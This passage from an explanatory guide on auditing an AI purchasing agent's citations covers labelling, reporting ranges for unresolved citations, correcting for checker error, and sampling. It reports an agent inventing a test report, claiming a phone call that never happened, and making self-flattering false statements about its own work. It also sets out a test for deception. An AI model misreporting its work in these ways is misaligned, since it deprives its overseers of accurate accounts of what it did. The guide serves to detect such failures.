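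The case for a stronger word than "fabricated" depends on patterns across many runs. Suppose an auditor finds 50 false statements that an agent made about its own work. If they were careless mistakes, some should understate the work, for example by listing a file as unread when the agent had read it. If 48 of the 50 exaggerate the work, and many contradict error messages in the agent's context, then the buyer needs to know that the errors consistently make the agent look better, which "deceptive" would convey and "fabricated" does not.

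But one-sided errors can have an innocent cause. If most of the reports in a model's training data describe finished work, the model may write out of habit that its own work is finished. A better test is to repeat the tasks after telling the agent that somebody will compare its report with the transcript. If the agent then reads more files, the warning has made it more thorough. If it reads no more than before but starts to report the gaps, it could have reported them all along and did so only when told of a check. This would be good evidence of deception in a practical sense, whether or not the model has anything like a human intention.

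An auditor who uses a stronger word, such as "deception", should apply it to a pattern across runs and describe those runs. The freezer log contains one invented report and one phone call that never happened, which is enough to support only the labels "fabricated source" and "false access claim".

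## How should an audit report its results when some citations stay unresolved?

An auditor can report on the freezer log by listing its six citations and labeling each one. A hospital that wants to know how reliable its purchasing agent is in general needs a rate, which depends on how the auditor treats unresolved citations. A hypothetical audit covers all 200 citations in the agent's decision logs for March.

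### Cheap checks first

The auditor runs four checks in order of cost, so that the expensive ones cover fewer citations.

| Check | Evidence that ends it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | An item that matches the citation, or positive evidence that there is none | 150 exist, 20 are invented, 30 are unresolved |
| **Access** | The relevant passage in the transcript before the claim, or a complete transcript without it | The agent received the passage for 108 of the 150 |
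| **Support** | A reading of the passage beside the claim | 126 of the 150 support the claim, 24 don't |
| **Outside confirmation** | A reply or record from someone independent of the agent | Only for citations that decided a purchase |

Software matches 140 of the 200 citations to real sources. The auditor checks the other 60 by hand and finds ten under slightly different titles. For another 20, the auditor finds positive evidence that they were fabricated, such as a report number missing from the issuer's complete register. The last 30 stay unresolved after the auditor has searched every place on a list drawn up in advance. Without such a list, the auditor might stop searching early out of fatigue.

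Of the 150 citations to real sources, 96 are grounded, 30 are supported but not accessed, and 24 are unsupported. The transcripts are complete and contain nothing from the 30 unresolved sources.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for software that checks bibliographies, tested a similar sequence on 1,119 entries. A rule-based program settled the easy entries and passed the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model could make up to five lookups for each. When entries that neither could settle were counted as faulty, the two together caught 99.0% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. When Sonnet handled every entry itself and could call the program as a tool, it caught the same share but wrongly flagged 43.1%. Models working this way tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found no match. The figures for the sequence are a best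 case, because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark.

Expert time costs much more than machine time. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), an automated support check cost about 1.1 US cents per citation, mostly for processing the source's full text, so 150 checks would cost less than two dollars. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring expert time as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. At ten minutes each, the same 150 checks would take an expert 25 hours.

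### Who may overrule a label

Several checkers may handle the same citation, so the audit needs a written rule for whose label stands. The rule should cover labels that pass a citation as well as those that fail it. Naboulsi points out that researchers who recheck items passed by an automated check find a fair number that shouldn't have passed.

The hospital could use these rules:

- Software may mark a source as existing if the main fields match, but a failed lookup leaves existence unknown.
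- Only a person may record that a source doesn't exist, and must attach the positive evidence.
- A later checker may change any label, good or bad, by recording new evidence or a specific mistake in the earlier check.
- The agent may point to evidence but can't change a label.
- A second person rechecks a random share of all labels.

The last rule applies to human verdicts too. Woo and colleagues had a fourth evaluator repeat 90 of the human judgements in their study. The evaluator disagreed with 21 and was stricter in 18 of those.

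### A range for the unresolved cases

Each of the 30 unresolved sources may or may not be invented, so the audit gives a range:

lowest rate = invented ÷ all citations = 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

highest rate = (invented + unresolved) ÷ all citations = 50 ÷ 200 = 25%

The 15-percentage-point gap is the share of citations that are unresolved. The auditor can narrow it by resolving more of them or by making an assumption about them.

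In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) used the same reasoning when few people had been tested for the virus. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, and they put the share infected between 0.1% and 51.7%. They argued that such a range is more informative than a single number based on poorly justified assumptions. Even this range depended on their assumption that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones.

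A similar assumption can narrow the hospital's range. Real sources are usually easy to confirm because the auditor only has to find them, while proving that a source is invented takes a complete register or a conflicting record. Of the 170 settled citations, 20 (11.8%) were invented, and the unresolved ones are probably at least as likely to be. If so, between 11.8% and 25% of all 200 citations are invented. The auditor should report both ranges and state the assumption behind the second.

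Each label has its own range. The rate of unsupported citations is between 12% and 27%, depending on how many of the unresolved ones turn out to be unsupported. The grounded rate is exactly 48%, because the agent didn't open the sources for any of the unresolved citations, so none of them can be grounded. The invented and unsupported rates can't both reach their upper limits, since both limits count the same 30 unresolved citations.

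### Two common shortcuts

| Treatment of the 30 unresolved citations | Calculation | Reported rate of invention |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 ÷ 170 | 11.8% |
| Count them as failures | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |
| Report the range | 20 ÷ 200 to 50 ÷ 200 | 10–25% |

Dropping the unresolved citations treats them as if they were fabricated at the same rate as the resolved ones, and it rewards auditors for stopping early. An auditor who stopped after finding the 150 real sources and dropped the other 50 citations would report that none were fabricated. Reporting a range that includes those 50 would give 0–25%, which shows how much work the auditor left undone.

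Leaving out undecided entries can also make a checking tool look better than it is. Kim and colleagues' rule-based program caught 99.2% of faulty entries when they left out the 14% of entries it couldn't decide. When they counted those entries as genuine, it caught 82.0%. They recommend reporting how many entries a tool decided and giving a second score that counts every undecided entry as flagged.

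Other researchers count unresolved cases as failures. The software in *GhostCite* (2026) runs a series of lookups and labels a citation invalid if none succeeds. The human annotators for *CiteAudit* followed a similar rule.

When financial auditors test whether a company followed its own procedures, they ordinarily count any item they can't check as a deviation. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, sets this rule, and the Australian standard from the AUASB has a similar one. The rule makes sense because a company is responsible for keeping its own documents, so a missing one is itself a failure. A hospital could likewise require its agent's operator to produce every cited source. It could then report that the operator failed to do so for 25% of citations, though it would be wrong to say that the agent invented 25% of them.

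The PCAOB has a more flexible rule for testing amounts in the accounts. If the auditor's conclusion would stay the same even if every unchecked item were wrong, the auditor can leave those items alone. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways to get the evidence. Suppose the hospital will stop using the agent if more than 5% of its sources are invented. The rate is at least 10%, so the hospital can make that decision without resolving the 30 unresolved citations. If the limit were 15%, the decision would depend on them.

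An audit can check some of its unresolved citations by hand. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, did this for 35 citations that their software couldn't resolve. Sixteen were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unresolved. They then recalculated their results as if all their unresolved citations split in the same proportions. This raised the fabrication rates but didn't change which models and prompts did worse.

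The hospital shouldn't apply those proportions to its own citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, only 6% of the citations that databases couldn't confirm looked like outright fabrications. The mix in an unresolved group depends on the models, the databases and the matching rules, so the auditor has to sample the hospital's own 30 unresolved citations.

The finding could read: "Of 200 citations, 20 (10%) refer to sources that don't exist. We could not establish whether the sources for another 30 (15%) exist, so the true rate of citations to nonexistent sources is between 10% and 25%."

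### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

This audit counted 20 sources as invented, each on positive evidence. Many published fabrication rates instead come from software whose flags nobody has reviewed. Those rates need to be corrected for the software's errors, even if it classified every citation.

The correction uses two measures of the checker. Sensitivity is the share of invented citations that it flags, and specificity is the share of genuine citations that it passes. The flags include both correct and false ones:

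flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who described it for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 10% of 200 citations. The estimated share of invented citations is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 5.9%, which is about 12 citations. The software catches about 11 of them and wrongly flags about nine of the 188 genuine ones, so nearly half of its 20 flags are wrong. The formula doesn't show which flags are wrong, so a person has to review each one before anyone acts on it.

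Woo and colleagues used a simpler correction, multiplying each system's number of flags by the share that people had confirmed. Their own research system had 420 flags and a confirmed share of 75.6%, which gave a corrected count of 317. This removes the expected false flags but doesn't add the faults that the checker missed.

The auditor measures the checker's sensitivity and specificity by running it on citations that people have already labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in both measures. If the auditor had measured them on 100 invented and 100 genuine citations, the 95% interval around 5.9% would run from 0 to about 13%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from specificity. The estimate would be 9.1% if specificity were really 98%, and 1.2%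 if it were 91%.

The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the software flagged only 4% of the citations, the estimate would be −1.2%, because software with a specificity of 95% should flag at least 5%. The auditor should then recheck the specificity instead of just reporting zero.

A low flagged rate is not reassuring if the checker is weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If a checker has a one-in-five chance of catching each invented citation and the log contains five, it will miss all five about a third of the time.

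The checker's error rates may not carry over from one agent to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well the same model judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. The hospital should therefore calibrate the checker on its own agent's citations instead of relying on the seller's figures.

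### When the auditor can check only a sample

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 citations in April, too many to check by hand. The auditor draws 60 at random, resolves every one and finds no invented sources. If 5% of the citations were invented, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The 95% upper limit on the share of invented citations is therefore about 5%. The PCAOB gives an example with the same numbers. If the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, finding no deviations in 60 items is acceptable, but finding two or more may not be.

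One invented source among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. If three of the 60 stay unresolved and the auditor counts them as failures, the limit is about 12%. The calculation assumes that the checks are always right. If the checker catches 90% of invented sources and finds none, the limit is 5.4%.

A sample can show how reliable the agent's citations are overall, but it probably won't include the one that decided a purchase, because each citation has only a 6% chance of being among the 60 sampled. If the hospital chose a freezer because of a test report, someone has to check that report. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors likewise examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample.

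The auditor could therefore check all 100 citations that decided a purchase and sample 60 of the other 900. To find the 100, the auditor asks of each reason whether the hospital might have chosen differently without it. If six of the 100 are invented and the sample contains none, the best estimate for the whole log is six invented citations in 1,000. The upper limit is about 44 for the other 900, which makes it about 50, or 5%, for the whole log. The auditor shouldn't apply the 6% rate from the fully checked group to the rest, because that group wasn't chosen at random.

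### What each label should lead to

| Label | What to do with the log entry | What to do about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated source** | Remove the source and look for a real one | Reconsider the decision without this reason |
| **Unverified** | Obtain the source or the missing record | Don't rely on this reason until someone has settled it |
| **Unsupported** | Rewrite the claim to match the source, or find a better source | Check whether the corrected claim still favours the choice |
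| **Supported but not accessed** | Keep the claim, and note that the agent didn't open the source | Check that the source is current |
| **False access claim** | Correct the statement about what the agent did | Recheck every reason that depended on it |
| **Grounded** | Leave it as it is | Confirm it elsewhere if a mistake would be serious |

A decision can stand after an invented source is removed if other sources support the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion and cited a page that the researchers couldn't find, either live or in the Wayback Machine. They concluded that the page had never existed, though its absence from the archive doesn't prove that. Other sources confirmed the price, so the claim needed a new citation. The freezer's invented test report is more serious if nobody else has measured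 how well the freezer holds its temperature.

In the same study's example of a claim to rewrite, an agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November. An editor can correct the date and keep the citation. Whoever relied on the claim still has to check whether the date mattered.

*ScientistOne* (2026), a system that writes research papers, automatically drops any claim tagged "unsourced" and records a code for the reason. That works for a draft, but deleting a claim from a log of past decisions would hide why the hospital bought the freezer. Corrections to the log should appear beside the original words, with the date and the name of the person who made them.

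The auditor should also look for the cause of each fault. If an agent cites an old edition because its instructions link to that edition, the instructions need to be changed. If an agent reported a phone call that never happened, the auditor should check its other statements about its own actions, including any outside the original sample.

### What the audit record should keep

A second auditor should be able to repeat each check without asking the first one what happened. For every citation, the record needs:

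- the agent's exact claim, and the cited passage
- a stored copy of the source as the agent received it, with its address and checksum
- the time the agent received it and the time of the check
- the checker's name, or the model, its version and its instructions
- the label, the reason for it and the evidence behind it
- for an unresolved citation, the places searched and what stopped the search
- any earlier label, with who changed it and why

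The record that Rasheed and colleagues propose for each source has similar basic fields: an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time. Details about the checker are easy to leave out. Only three of the 42 result files that Kim and colleagues released include both the time of the run and a checksum of the data tested, and none includes the version of the checking tool.

A model's name and the date matter because a hosted model can change under the same name. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark entries in May and September 2026. It wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May and 15.4% in September.
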